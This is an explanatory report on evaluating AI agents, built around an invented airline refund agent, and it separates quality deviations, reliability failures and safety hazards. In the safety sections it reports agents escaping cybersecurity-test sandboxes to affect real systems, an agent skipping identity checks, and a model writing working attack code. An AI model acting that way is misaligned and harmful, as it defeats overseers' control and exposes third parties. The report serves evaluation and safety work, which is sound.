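# Distinguishing quality deviations, reliability failures and safety hazards in evaluating AI models

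## What do quality deviation, reliability failure and safety hazard mean?

Evaluators run an AI system on test cases and compare what it does with what it should have done. When the two differ, they have to work out what kind of difference it is. It may be a quality deviation, such as a reply that is correct but awkward, a reliability failure, where the system does its job on some attempts and not on others, or a safety hazard, where someone could come to harm. The kind of difference affects what the evaluators measure next, how much evidence they need, and whether the system should stay in service.

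The vocabulary comes from three engineering traditions. Quality management developed in manufacturing, where Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs promoted statistical control of production processes in the 1920s. Reliability engineering took its modern form in the US military in the 1940s, when vacuum tubes in radar sets kept failing. In system safety, engineers look for hazards before an accident happens so that they can remove or control them. No standard prescribes sorting AI behaviour into quality deviations, reliability failures and safety hazards, and the borrowed terms are not always consistent with each other.

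### A running example

Suppose an airline uses an AI agent, a model that takes actions through tools, on its customer-service line. The agent uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. It can look up bookings, read the refund rules, issue refunds and transfer callers to staff. The airline's rules give a full refund to customers who cancel within 24 hours of booking, and they allow the agent to give out account data only after the caller has passed an identity check.

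The target is what the agent should do in a given case, whether someone wrote it down or everyone simply takes it for granted. A departure is any difference between the target and what the agent did, before anyone has classified it. Consider three departures:

- A customer qualifies for a refund and the agent pays the right amount, but its message runs to four paragraphs, gives the amount twice and ends with baggage rules that nobody asked about.
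- Evaluators give the agent the same qualifying refund request ten times. It grants the refund seven times and denies it three times.
- A caller names a passenger, fails the identity check, and hears the passenger's home address and travel dates anyway.

The airline is invented, but the setting is realistic. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which Air Canada's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares.

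### Quality: requirements and nonconformities

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines the terms of quality management in its standard ISO 9000. The fifth edition, *Quality management* (2026), replaced the 2015 edition in May 2026. The final draft of the fifth edition defines quality as the "degree to which a set of inherent characteristics of an object fulfils requirements". It defines a requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated, generally implied or obligatory", where "generally implied" covers what people expect from custom or common practice.

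Quality comes in degrees, and unwritten expectations count towards it. Readability can be a requirement even if nobody at the airline has written "do not give the amount twice". ISO distinguishes quality from grade, which ranks things that have the same use but different requirements. One of its examples is the class of an airline ticket. Lacking the features of a business seat does not make an economy seat defective. Similarly, an agent that the airline designed to answer in one line is not worse in quality just because a competitor's agent writes warm paragraphs.

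The 2015 edition defines a nonconformity as the "non-fulfilment of a requirement", and the glossary entry *Nonconformity* repeats this wording. The requirement may come from a regulation, a contract or an internal procedure. The 2015 edition defines a defect more narrowly, as a nonconformity related to an intended or specified use. The European Union Agency for Railways reproduces that definition in its glossary entry *Defect*, along with ISO's note that the distinction between the two terms has legal connotations, particularly for product and service liability.

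"Quality deviation" here differs slightly from both terms and means a departure that makes the output worse, or merely different, but stays within what the use can tolerate. A nonconformity is any unmet requirement, however serious, so the three wrong denials and the disclosed address are nonconformities too. The four-paragraph message is a quality deviation because the customer gets the right money and can find the amount. Whether its length is tolerable depends on the use. If the airline sent its replies as text messages that cut off after 160 characters, the customer might not see the decision at all, which would not be tolerable.

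### Reliability: faults, errors and failures

The definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004) are a good starting point for failure and reliability. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues put them forward as a minimum consensus among specialists. They define a system's function as what its makers intend it to do. A system delivers correct service when its behaviour, as its users perceive it, implements that function. A service failure occurs when the delivered service deviates from correct service.

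A service can fail because it breaks its specification or because the specification doesn't adequately describe the intended function. The second kind of failure matters a good deal for AI systems, whose instructions are often a page of ordinary prose. For example, an agent can follow a badly drafted refund rule exactly and still fail.

A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error, and an error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. Suppose the airline's document store holds two versions of the refund rules, one of them out of date. The outdated document is a fault, which stays dormant until the agent retrieves it. The agent's working text then contains the statement that the fare is non-refundable, which is an error. The failure occurs when the customer receives the denial. If an automatic check had compared the decision with the booking record and corrected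 it before the message went out, the error would not have led to a failure. An evaluator can count failures by reading only the replies, but needs logs to find the errors and a diagnosis to find the faults.

Khlaaf (2023) warns in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that these terms have no consistent meaning across standards and domains. That paper follows a different standard vocabulary, in which a fault is the manifestation of an error. This report uses the reverse order, so "fault" always means the cause.

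Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as "continuity of correct service", so it shows over many occasions, whereas a service failure is a single event. A reliability failure is therefore a failure to deliver the required function consistently under the stated conditions. Each of the three wrong denials is a service failure, and the seven-to-three pattern is the reliability failure. An evaluator who had tried the request only once would probably have missed the pattern and concluded either that the agent handles such refunds correctly or that it has the rule wrong.

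Classical engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system performs its required function for a stated period under stated operating conditions. This is written R(t) = P(T > t), where T is the time until the first failure under those conditions. For a system that responds to separate requests, engineers can count requests instead of hours, and R(n) is then the probability that the system handles n requests without a failure.

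The definition has three conditions, and a claim such as "the agent is 98 percent reliable" means little until someone specifies all three.

Evaluators must define what counts as a failure, such as whether an awkward message counts or only a wrong refund decision. Pan and colleagues argue that for AI systems the definition has to cover unacceptable processes as well as incorrect outcomes, so an unauthorised action is a failure even if the customer ends up with the right amount. They would also count a handover to a person as a success when the system makes it after detecting that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported. An evaluator who scored every handover as a failure would count more failures in the same transcripts.

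Reliability must be measured over a stated period or number of demands. If an agent handles one request correctly with probability 0.98, and requests succeed or fail independently, the same agent handles 50 in a row correctly with probability 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 0.36. Evaluators also have to choose the unit, and Pan and colleagues suggest miles, task-hours or tool calls, depending on the system.

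The operating conditions must also be stated. The 98 percent may come from requests in English, with the booking database working normally and callers who are honest about who they are. If so, it is no evidence of performance in Portuguese, during a database outage or with fraudulent callers. These conditions are hard to hold fixed for an agent, because its model, documents and tools all change while it is in use.

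### Safety: hazard, harm, severity and risk

Khlaaf, writing for the security firm Trail of Bits, takes the safety terms from system safety engineering. Hazards are "conditions that can result in a system producing harm" or other undesirable effects on health, life, assets or the environment. Severity is how bad the consequence is or could credibly be. Risk combines the probability of the harmful event with its severity.

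A hazard is thus a condition, and it can exist for months without hurting anyone. In the airline's case, the hazard is that the agent can access account data and will release it to someone who has not passed the identity check. This hazard existed before the call came in. It is the same whether the caller was a husband who wanted to know when to drive to the airport, in which case no harm followed, or a stalker who now has an address.

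A hypothetical example shows how risk differs from hazard. Suppose one call in 1,000 comes from an impostor, and the agent discloses customer information to one impostor in five. Then one call in 5,000 ends in a disclosure, or 20 a month for an airline that takes 100,000 calls a month. That figure measures only probability, and risk also depends on how severe the harm is. If the agent can see only frequent-flyer points, those disclosures would embarrass the airline, but if it can see home addresses and travel dates, they could lead to burglary or worse.

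Khlaaf also distinguishes safety from meeting requirements, and complains that AI developers often treat the two as the same. A system requirement expresses what the stakeholders want the system to do. In engineering, safety means preventing the system from having undesirable or harmful effects on its environment, and the harm may arise from the stakeholders' intent itself. If the airline had told its agent to answer any question about any booking, the disclosure would have followed the instructions exactly, but the hazard would still have existed.

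Other definitions of safety are narrower. Avižienis and colleagues define it as the "absence of catastrophic consequences on the user(s) and the environment", and list it beside reliability as a separate attribute of a dependable system. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead treats safety as one dimension of reliability, and defines it as limits on how severe the consequences of operational failures become.

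### What exactly do evaluators test?

So far this section has discussed the airline's agent as a whole, but the language model is only one part of it. In *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024) distinguish model evaluation, which assesses an AI model against set criteria or general benchmarks, from system evaluation, which assesses the complete system in the same way and also assesses its risks and wider impact. In their example, testing the model that recognises objects while a car parks does not by itself establish that the car is safe, because the car must also manoeuvre precisely and avoid obstacles.

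To test the airline's model, an evaluator might paste in the refund rules and a description of a booking and ask whether the fare is refundable. To test the system, the evaluator connects the model to a copy of the booking database, the identity check and the refund tool, and then plays the customer. The system can perform better or worse than the model does alone. Even if the model would disclose an address, it does no damage if the lookup tool returns nothing until the identity check has succeeded. But a model that interprets refund rules perfectly will still deny valid refunds if the document store supplies last year's rules. Pan and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it, although no component appears to have failed on its own. They conclude that a reliability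 claim needs measurements on the exact configuration in use, and that whoever changes a prompt, a model or a tool should retest the parts that the change affects.

A run is one attempt by the system at one task. Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, so two runs of the same task can end differently. Rabanser and colleagues therefore run every task several times, score each run as a success or a failure, and calculate a success rate for each task. For the airline's repeated refund request, the rate would be 0.7. They say that "inconsistent approvals or denials" erode users' trust.

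A short program can score some runs, for example by comparing a refund with the booking record. Judging whether a message is clumsy, or whether a long conversation revealed personal data partway through, requires reading the transcript, and having people read thousands of transcripts is slow and expensive. Evaluators therefore often use a judge model, a language model that grades the outputs or actions of another model. Rabanser and colleagues use one to check each task for violations of constraints such as a ban on exposing personal data. A judge model also makes mistakes, so a violation rate based on its verdicts reflects its errors as well as the agent's.

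The operating envelope is the set of users, inputs, tools, permissions and conditions for which a claim about the system should hold. It is the modern form of the classical "stated operating conditions", and Pan and colleagues include expected drift in context and the attacks the system should withstand. Khlaaf borrows a similar idea from automated driving, the operational design domain, which describes the conditions under which a vehicle should behave properly. Khlaaf argues that without such a description, the risk of general-purpose models is intractable to evaluate because they have too many possible uses.

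The airline's envelope might cover adult customers who write or speak in English about their own bookings, with refunds of up to 500 dollars and a working database. The limit to customers' own bookings is a concern because it excludes impostors, so even a year of testing within the envelope might produce no evidence about what the agent does when an impostor calls.

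## Are the three categories steps on one scale?

The airline agent's three departures seem to differ mainly in severity. Denying three valid refunds out of ten is worse than sending a rambling message, and giving a passenger's address to a stranger is worse still. If the categories were steps on one scale, a safety hazard would be a severe reliability failure, and a reliability failure would be a severe quality deviation. Evaluators could then use a single count of departures, weighted by severity, and anything that made the agent fail less often would also make it safer.

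Even quality deviations and reliability failures don't fall on one scale. Suppose one agent always pays the correct refund but always buries the amount in four paragraphs. Longer messages wouldn't make it less reliable, as long as customers could still find the amount. Another agent writes short, clear messages but wrongly denies three in ten requests. Each of those denials may be better written than anything the first agent produces. An evaluator can see a quality deviation in one output, but needs many outputs to see a reliability failure.

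### Reliable but unsafe, safe but unreliable

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued since the 1990s that reliability and safety are different properties. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) define reliability in the classical way, by whether a component meets its specified requirements, and safety as freedom from unacceptable losses. They write that "One does not imply nor require the other". One of their examples is the Chernobyl reactor design, which has a calculated mean time between failures of 10,000 years.

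Software can meet its requirements every time and still cause an accident, because the requirements can be wrong. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and cooling water to a condenser. Its programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. The computer had just released catalyst into the reactor and begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were, so the cooling water stayed at a low rate. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

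Every component worked as specified. Testing the software with that oil signal a thousand times would have produced a thousand correct responses. Leveson adds that there would have been no point in measuring the probability of such a sequence, because engineers who knew about it would have changed the design so that the water valve opened before the catalyst valve.

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in a similar way. The spacecraft's legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was normal. The software was required to treat those signals as a sign that the spacecraft had landed, so it shut down the engines and the spacecraft crashed. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) traces most software-related accidents to this kind of misunderstanding about what the software should do in some circumstance.

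*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, uses facial recognition as its example of an AI system that is reliable but unsafe. A facial recognition system can work perfectly and help malicious operators marginalise particular people or groups. An evaluator who measured only its error rate would record each more accurate version as an improvement, even though it made those people easier to find.

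Safe systems also commonly contain unreliable components. Air traffic controllers make mistakes, but Leveson and colleagues explain that the system keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake before it affects safety. Dobbe gives an AI example from aviation, where weather models are sometimes wrong. A wrong forecast may cost money, but real-time measurements correct it and pilots are trained for sudden weather changes. The example is an illustration without accident figures, and it holds only while the measurements and trained pilots are in place.

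A departure can even remove a hazard. Dulac and colleagues use "unreliable but safe" to describe operators who prevent an accident by ignoring an unsafe procedure. If the airline's instructions were to answer any question about any booking, an agent that sometimes refused to read out a stranger's address would be departing from its target, but each refusal would leave passengers better off.

### Does the argument depend on a narrow definition of failure?

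A critic could reply that the reactor's control system did fail. Leveson measures reliability against specified requirements, but for Avižienis and colleagues, a service also fails when its specification does not adequately describe the intended function. The control system was not intended to release the reactor's contents. Under this broader definition, both the reactor accident and the Mars accident count as failures.

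The broader definition brings reliability and safety closer together, but it doesn't put them on one scale. Leveson and colleagues distinguish a system's mission from the constraints on how it may carry it out. A chemical plant's mission is to produce chemicals, and one constraint is that it must not poison its neighbours. A plant can produce chemicals very reliably while poisoning its neighbours. A plant that is never built is entirely safe, but it is unreliable with respect to its mission because it produces nothing.

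Improving one property can also damage the other. Aircraft carriers would have fewer accidents if they slowed down landings and allowed only the most experienced pilots to land, and only in perfect weather, but they would be much less useful for training pilots for combat. Leveson gives an example of the opposite tradeoff. Making a tank stronger relative to its working pressure makes a rupture less likely, but often introduces new dangers of an explosion or chemical reaction if the tank does rupture.

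It is less settled how far Leveson's methods apply to AI. Her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats a system as a hierarchy of controls that includes managers and regulators as well as machines, and analysts use it to look for dangerous interactions. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) asks whether these techniques need to change for AI systems, which are often "specified inductively rather than procedurally". Investigators of the reactor accident could identify the wrong instruction, but a model that learned its behaviour from examples may not have one.

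### Hazards without a faulty component

Car makers met the same problem when they began to let cars brake and steer using cameras and radar. Their main functional safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. ISO 21448, first published in 2019 and issued as a full standard in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise without a malfunction. The cause may be a sensor that cannot perceive enough for the task, a specification that leaves out a situation, or a driver who misuses the function in a foreseeable way.

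An emergency braking system may not brake for a pedestrian when low sun washes out its camera image, even if the camera meets its specification and the software processes the image as designed. A new camera of the same type wouldn't help. The engineers have to add another kind of sensor, limit the conditions in which the function operates, or redesign it. They also have to look for hazardous situations nobody has thought of yet, which a search for broken parts won't reveal.

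Language models fail more like this camera than like a worn-out brake cable. When a model misreads a refund rule, usually no part is broken. Because the 2019 version of the standard covers sensor limitations that cause failures even when every component works as designed, Rabanser and colleagues cite it under robustness, which they keep separate from safety. A standard with "safety" in its title can therefore be classed under either robustness or safety.

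### Safe failures and dangerous failures

Engineers who build protective equipment also sort failures by their direction. In IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, a dangerous failure stops a safety function from working when needed, as when a gas detector stays silent during a leak. A safe failure does not, and often just triggers the protection unnecessarily, as when the detector sounds with no gas present. The standard's probability targets apply to dangerous failures.

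The airline's identity check can fail in both directions. Take the earlier figures of 100,000 calls a month, 100 of them from impostors, and suppose that every impostor who passes the check obtains an address. The airline is choosing between a strict check and a relaxed one:

| Check | Genuine callers rejected | Impostors accepted | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4,995 (5%) | 1 (1%) | 4,996 |
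| Relaxed | 999 (1%) | 10 (10%) | 1,009 |

The relaxed check fails about a fifth as often but discloses ten times as many addresses. An airline that ranked the two checks by total failures would choose the more dangerous one and report that reliability had improved.

Whether a failure is safe here depends on the hazard. Rejecting a genuine caller is safe with respect to disclosure, but it might strand a passenger who needs to change a flight that night. On a medical advice line, the same rejection could be the dangerous failure.

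The same problem affects comparisons between agents. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that each complete 80 percent of their tasks. When the first fails, it misnames a folder or misplaces a file, and somebody fixes it in seconds. When the second fails, it permanently deletes documents from a shared drive and overwrites a configuration file that takes engineers hours to reconstruct. No sensible organisation would treat the two agents as interchangeable despite their equal success rates.

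### When the system does exactly what someone wanted

Khlaaf extends the distinction between requirements and safety to value alignment, which means designing AI systems so that their goals and behaviour match human values. Human values are among the things stakeholders want, so Khlaaf classes alignment as a requirement. Safety engineers ask what harm could follow even if the system met its requirements, then add functions that make the harm less likely or less severe. At the airline, "answer customers' questions about bookings" is a requirement, and "release nothing until the caller has passed the identity check" is a safety requirement that comes from considering who might call.

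An alignment researcher might object that human values include not harming people, so a fully aligned system would be safe by definition. Khlaaf answers that even well-intentioned specifications produce harms that nobody explored, particularly in such complex and widely used systems, so they still need a risk assessment and additional oversight. The objection has some force if alignment is perfect, but it is less useful to an evaluator, who has to work with whatever intent the developers managed to specify.

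Dangerous capabilities are the hardest case for the single scale. These are abilities that would let someone cause serious harm, such as finding and exploiting flaws in other people's software. Suppose a developer builds a model to help security testers, and a user asks it for a program that breaks into a certain type of server. If the model writes a working program, it has met its target, so an evaluator who records only departures from the target would record nothing, even though the user may be a criminal. If the developer had told the model to refuse such requests, the same reply would be a departure, but the hazard would be the same because the program would work equally well.

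Reliability makes this hazard worse, because a model that writes a working attack nine times out of ten is more useful to a criminal than one that does so once in ten. But a one-in-ten success rate, which would be too low for an airline to deploy a refund agent, still gives little protection if the criminal can keep trying and can tell when an attack works. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one working attack in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

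Evaluators therefore have to test directly for what a model can do, then ask who could use those capabilities and what would stop them. The safety score that Rabanser and colleagues propose isn't meant for this, since their study excludes adversarial attacks and scores only what happens when an agent does legitimate work. An agent could get a perfect score and still be able to write an attack.

### The case for putting safety inside reliability

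*From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025), by contrast, treats safety as part of reliability. It keeps the classical definition of reliability but defines the required function of generative AI as producing outputs that are "trustworthy, factual, safe, and contextually appropriate", so an unsafe output is a reliability failure. This gives evaluators a reason to include safety in routine testing. However, a wrong date and instructions for making a poison can enter the same failure count unless evaluators record severity separately.

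Rabanser and colleagues make safety one of four dimensions of reliability, on the grounds that every safety-critical industry takes the consequences of failure into account. But their overall reliability score averages only consistency, predictability and robustness. They leave safety out because violations are rare and can be extreme, so an average would hide them.

Averaging the safety score with the scores on the other three dimensions could be badly misleading. Rabanser and colleagues define the safety score as 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, where the most severe violations count as 1. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of the other dimensions and causes a catastrophe in one task out of every hundred. Its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1, or 0.99, and including that score would raise the average from 0.80 to about 0.85. The safety score can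 also mislead on its own, because an agent that commits a minor violation, with a severity of 0.25, in four tasks out of a hundred also scores 0.99. An evaluator needs to see the violation rate and the severity separately, and Rabanser and colleagues report both.

They treat safety as a hard constraint, so any decline in it is a breach that better scores elsewhere cannot offset. They also warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while it pursues goals that conflict with what its user wants. Their position is close to Leveson's in practice, although they use "reliability" as the overall term, with safety included in it.

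In some cybersecurity evaluations, testers ask an agent to attack practice targets inside a sandbox, an environment that should be isolated from the outside world. Agents have got out of these sandboxes and affected real systems. Pan and colleagues call even these incidents reliability failures "because operation departed from the specified test envelope".

In classical reliability engineering, if a pump rated for 60 degrees breaks at 90, the failure doesn't count against its reliability because the pump was outside its operating envelope. An agent, unlike a pump, can leave its envelope through its own actions. Pan and colleagues in effect make staying inside the envelope part of the agent's required function, which seems reasonable for a system that chooses its own targets.

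The label affects what an evaluator does next. Suppose an agent escapes once in 2,000 runs and nobody is harmed. An evaluator who thinks only about reliability will ask how often this happens and whether the latest fix has reduced the rate. The agent stayed inside in 99.95 percent of runs, which looks excellent by that measure. An evaluator looking for hazards will treat one escape as enough reason to stop, then ask what the agent could have reached and how to close the route before the next run.

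Calling the escape a reliability failure puts it on record even if the agent completed its task and did no damage. An evaluator who recorded only harm would miss it. But the label depends on how carefully someone specified what the agent was allowed to do. If the testers left a network connection open and allowed its use, an agent could use the connection without departing from the specification. A hazard analysis could have identified the open connection before the first run.

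An evaluator can use both labels, because the escape is an event that belongs in the failure count and the open connection is a condition that remains a hazard until someone closes it. Pan and colleagues recommend controls that the agent cannot change, including isolated sandboxes, network access blocked by default, lists of permitted targets and kill switches.

### When small failures add up to a hazard

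Safety does depend on reliability when a safety function has to work. Khlaaf describes the usual procedure in safety-critical engineering. Engineers identify the hazards, decide how much risk is tolerable, and create safety functions to reduce the risk to that level. They then set a target for each function's probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it will not work when needed.

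The strict identity check fails on 1 percent of impostors, so 100 impostor calls a month lead to about one disclosure. If a fraud ring raises the number of impostor calls to 1,000, there will be about ten disclosures a month, even though the check is just as reliable. To decide whether 1 percent is good enough, the airline needs to know how often impostors call and what they could do with an address.

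Failures of a safety function can also look trivial. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an airline agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered the booking reference. The caller is the real account holder and gets the right result, so a reviewer who looked only at the outcome might not record a departure. But anyone who guessed a booking reference could change someone else's booking the same way, so regularly skipping the check is a safety hazard.

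The safety function can be a person who checks the model's output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that programmers review a coding assistant's suggestions before using them, so an inconsistent suggestion is annoying but not dangerous. Suppose the airline's agent drafts 200 refund decisions a day and gets 20 wrong, and a staff member catches 19 of those, so one wrong decision a day reaches a customer. If the airline removes the reviewer, all 20 reach customers, even though the agent is no less accurate. This would be an expensive reliability problem for refunds, but it would be a safety hazard if the agent were drafting medication doses.

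An AI model might serve as the safety function, for example by checking another agent's actions before they take effect. Khlaaf considers it difficult to set a target for such a function, because learned models can fail in new and unpredictable ways that engineers cannot quantify as they can the failures of conventional control equipment.

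## When is a departure only ordinary variation?

An AI system rarely gets the same score on two tests, even if nobody has changed it in between. Suppose the airline's agent handles 400 of 500 customer requests correctly in a test, or 80 percent. A month later, a new version handles 410 of 500, or 82 percent. The new version may be better, but chance could easily have produced a difference of ten requests.

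### Why does an unchanged model give different results?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic explains in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) that its Claude models sample only from the most probable tokens, typically those that together make up 99 or 99.9 percent of the probability.

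Evaluators can remove this randomness by setting the temperature, a number that controls how random the choice is, to zero. The software should then always pick the most probable token. The output can still vary because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a calculator that kept only four digits would give 1,000 if it added 0.4 to 1,000 and then added 0.4 again, because it would round each sum down. If it added the two small numbers first and then the 1,000, it would give 1,001. Servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can determine which one the software picks. Rabanser and colleagues count this effect among the known sources of inconsistent behaviour.

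The choice and wording of test questions also add variation. The airline's 500 requests are a sample of what customers might ask, and another 500 might include more missed connections and fewer simple refunds. Rabanser and colleagues test agents on reworded instructions because an agent that understands "cancel my subscription" may fail on "end my plan".

Graders disagree with one another, and a judge model can give the same transcript different grades on different runs. A judge model's mistakes can also shift the overall score. Suppose the agent is right 80 percent of the time, and the judge model rejects 5 percent of correct results and accepts 10 percent of wrong ones. The measured score is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10, or 78 percent. If the airline had previously used a perfect grader, it would see the score drop two points even though the agent had not changed. Testing more requests would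 not correct this, because the judge would make mistakes at the same rates.

### How large is the error bar on a pass rate?

If evaluators tested the agent on many random samples of 500 requests, the scores would scatter around its true success rate. The standard error measures that scatter. For a success rate p on n independent requests, it is √(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 80 percent on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. For a score of 82 percent, it is about 1.7. Roughly 95 percent of samples produce a score within two standard errors of the true rate, so a score of 80 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 76 to 84 percent.

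The difference between two scores is less certain than either score, because both vary. Its standard error is √(1.79² + 1.72²), or about 2.5 points, so the two-point improvement is only 0.8 standard errors. Two equally good agents would differ by at least that much in about 42 percent of such comparisons. The airline would need to test each version on about 3,100 requests for a two-point difference to reach two standard errors.

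### Comparing the same questions in pairs

That calculation treats the two versions as if they had answered different requests. If both answered the same 500, evaluators can compare them request by request, which largely removes the effect of the requests' difficulty. Only requests that one version got right and the other got wrong give evidence about which version is better.

If only the new version succeeds on b requests and only the old version on c, the standard error of the difference is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. In all three rows below, the old version scores 80 percent and the new one 82:

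| Only the new version succeeds | Only the old version succeeds | Standard error of the difference | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 72 | 2.5 points | 0.8 |
| 30 | 20 | 1.4 points | 1.4 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.9 points | 2.2 |

The top row shows what evaluators would expect if one version's success on a request were unrelated to the other's, in which case pairing doesn't help. In the bottom row, the versions' results differ on only 20 requests, and the new version succeeds on 15 of them. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 4 percent of the time. Readers who see only the totals, 80 and 82, can't tell these cases apart.

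Repeating a request adds less evidence than running a new one. Suppose the airline has only 50 requests and runs each ten times, which also gives 500 results. If the agent always succeeds on 40 requests and always fails on the other 10, the nine extra runs of each request add no information about how it would handle other requests. The standard error is 5.7 points, the same as for a single run of each request, but the formula with n = 500 would give 1.8.

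Most agents vary somewhat from run to run, so their standard error falls between those two figures. At 80 percent, the total variance of a single result is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Suppose 0.10 of this comes from differences between requests and 0.06 from differences between runs of the same request. Running each request ten times reduces only the second part, so the standard error is √((0.10 + 0.06/10)/50), or 4.6 points.

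The right standard error also depends on what the airline wants to know. If it reruns the same 50 requests after every update and only wants to know whether the agent still handles those, differences between requests do not add to the standard error, which is then √(0.06/10/50), or 1.1 points.

### Common causes and special causes

Shewhart worked on the same problem with telephone equipment, since no two manufactured parts are exactly alike. He distinguished between what engineers now call common causes and special causes of variation. Common causes are the many small influences always present in a process. A special cause is a particular change, such as a worn tool or a bad batch of metal.

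The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Engineers can find and remove a special cause, but common-cause variation has no single source, so they can reduce it only by changing the process, for example by giving the agent clearer refund rules.

Treating common causes as special ones makes things worse. Suppose a machine operator measures each part and corrects the setting by the full amount of the last error. If the errors are purely random, each new part combines its own error with the correction for the previous one, which doubles the variance. An airline that rewrites the agent's instructions after every bad day runs a similar risk.

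Shewhart's control chart helps engineers decide when to look for a special cause. Suppose the airline scores a fresh random sample of 500 requests every day. It draws a central line at the usual score, 80 percent, and limits three standard errors above and below it. The standard error is 1.79 points, so the limits are about 74.6 and 85.4 percent. The airline would treat a score of 77 as ordinary variation but would investigate a score of 74. It would also investigate a score of 87, which might mean that the judge model has started to accept wrong answers.

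With limits this wide, an unchanged agent triggers a false alarm on about one day in 370, but small changes also take longer to detect. If the agent's true success rate fell to 70 percent, the chart would almost certainly show it on the first day, but if it fell to 78 percent, a daily score would fall below the lower limit only about once a month.

Factories therefore often also treat eight scores in a row on the same side of the central line as a signal. This rule would catch the fall to 78 percent after about two and a half weeks on average, but on its own it would also produce a false alarm about every 255 days.

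These figures assume that the results are independent, which may not be true in real traffic. Pan and colleagues warn that dependence between successive results violates the simple assumptions behind control charts, and that field records often vary more than those assumptions predict. For example, a snowstorm can fill a day with rebooking requests that the agent handles badly. If the daily scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, limits set at 5.4 points will raise a false alarm on about one day in 14. The airline would do better to estimate the standard deviation from several weeks of stable operation.

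### What variation is tolerable?

Control limits describe how the agent usually performs, so an agent that wrongly denies one refund in five every month stays within its limits. The airline still has to decide how well it needs the agent to perform.

Evaluators have to set the tolerance according to how the model will be used. Suppose an airline uses an agent to decide 10,000 refund requests a month, and its staff can review 200 appeals a month. If every customer who is wrongly denied a refund appeals, the airline can tolerate wrong denials in at most 2 percent of requests. An agent that wrongly denies 20 percent would produce 2,000 appeals. The 2 percent limit can't be calculated from the agent's test scores, because it depends on how many appeals the staff can review.

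A difference can also be statistically certain but unimportant. Suppose the average reply grows from 60 words to 63, with a standard deviation of 30 words. With 100,000 replies before the change and 100,000 after, the difference is about 22 standard errors, but customers are unlikely to care. Conversely, if the agent disclosed one passenger's address in 500 requests, its score would fall by only 0.2 points, about a ninth of a standard error, but the airline could not accept the disclosure. Showing that such events are rare takes far more testing than estimating an average.

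Developers and users may disagree on how much variation is acceptable. In March 2026, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming agent, because long periods of reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) reports that internal tests had found slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks. Anthropic judged the loss acceptable, but users complained that the program felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change a month later.

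### When the target is wrong

An apparent departure can also come from an error in the target, such as a wrong answer key. If the key misstates the refund rules, an agent that follows the rules correctly will fail that question on every run. Repeated testing will then make the evaluators more confident in a false conclusion.

This has happened in tau-bench, a benchmark much like the airline's own test. In it, an agent serves simulated customers and must follow a company's rules while changing records in a database. Researchers found flaws in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and removing those tasks changed agents' scores.

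Flaws on that scale could reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose agent A passes 20 of the 26 sound tasks and 6 of the 24 flawed ones, while agent B passes 17 sound tasks and 12 flawed ones. B leads by 58 percent to 52 on all 50 tasks, but A leads by 77 percent to 65 on the sound ones.

Removing the flawed tasks, however, leaves only 26. A's score then has a standard error of more than 8 points, and in an unpaired comparison its 12-point lead is only about 0.9 times the standard error of the difference. The evaluators would have to write new tasks to find out whether A is better.

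People can also measure the same reply against different targets. In June 2026, Anthropic restricted its model Claude Fable 5 on some questions about language-model research, to stop competitors from using it to develop rival systems. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that these restrictions could alter a reply without the user knowing why, and that some users believed Claude was obstructing their work. A researcher who wanted help saw a departure, although the model may have done what Anthropic intended. Anthropic removed the restrictions after two days and admitted that hiding them had been a mistake.

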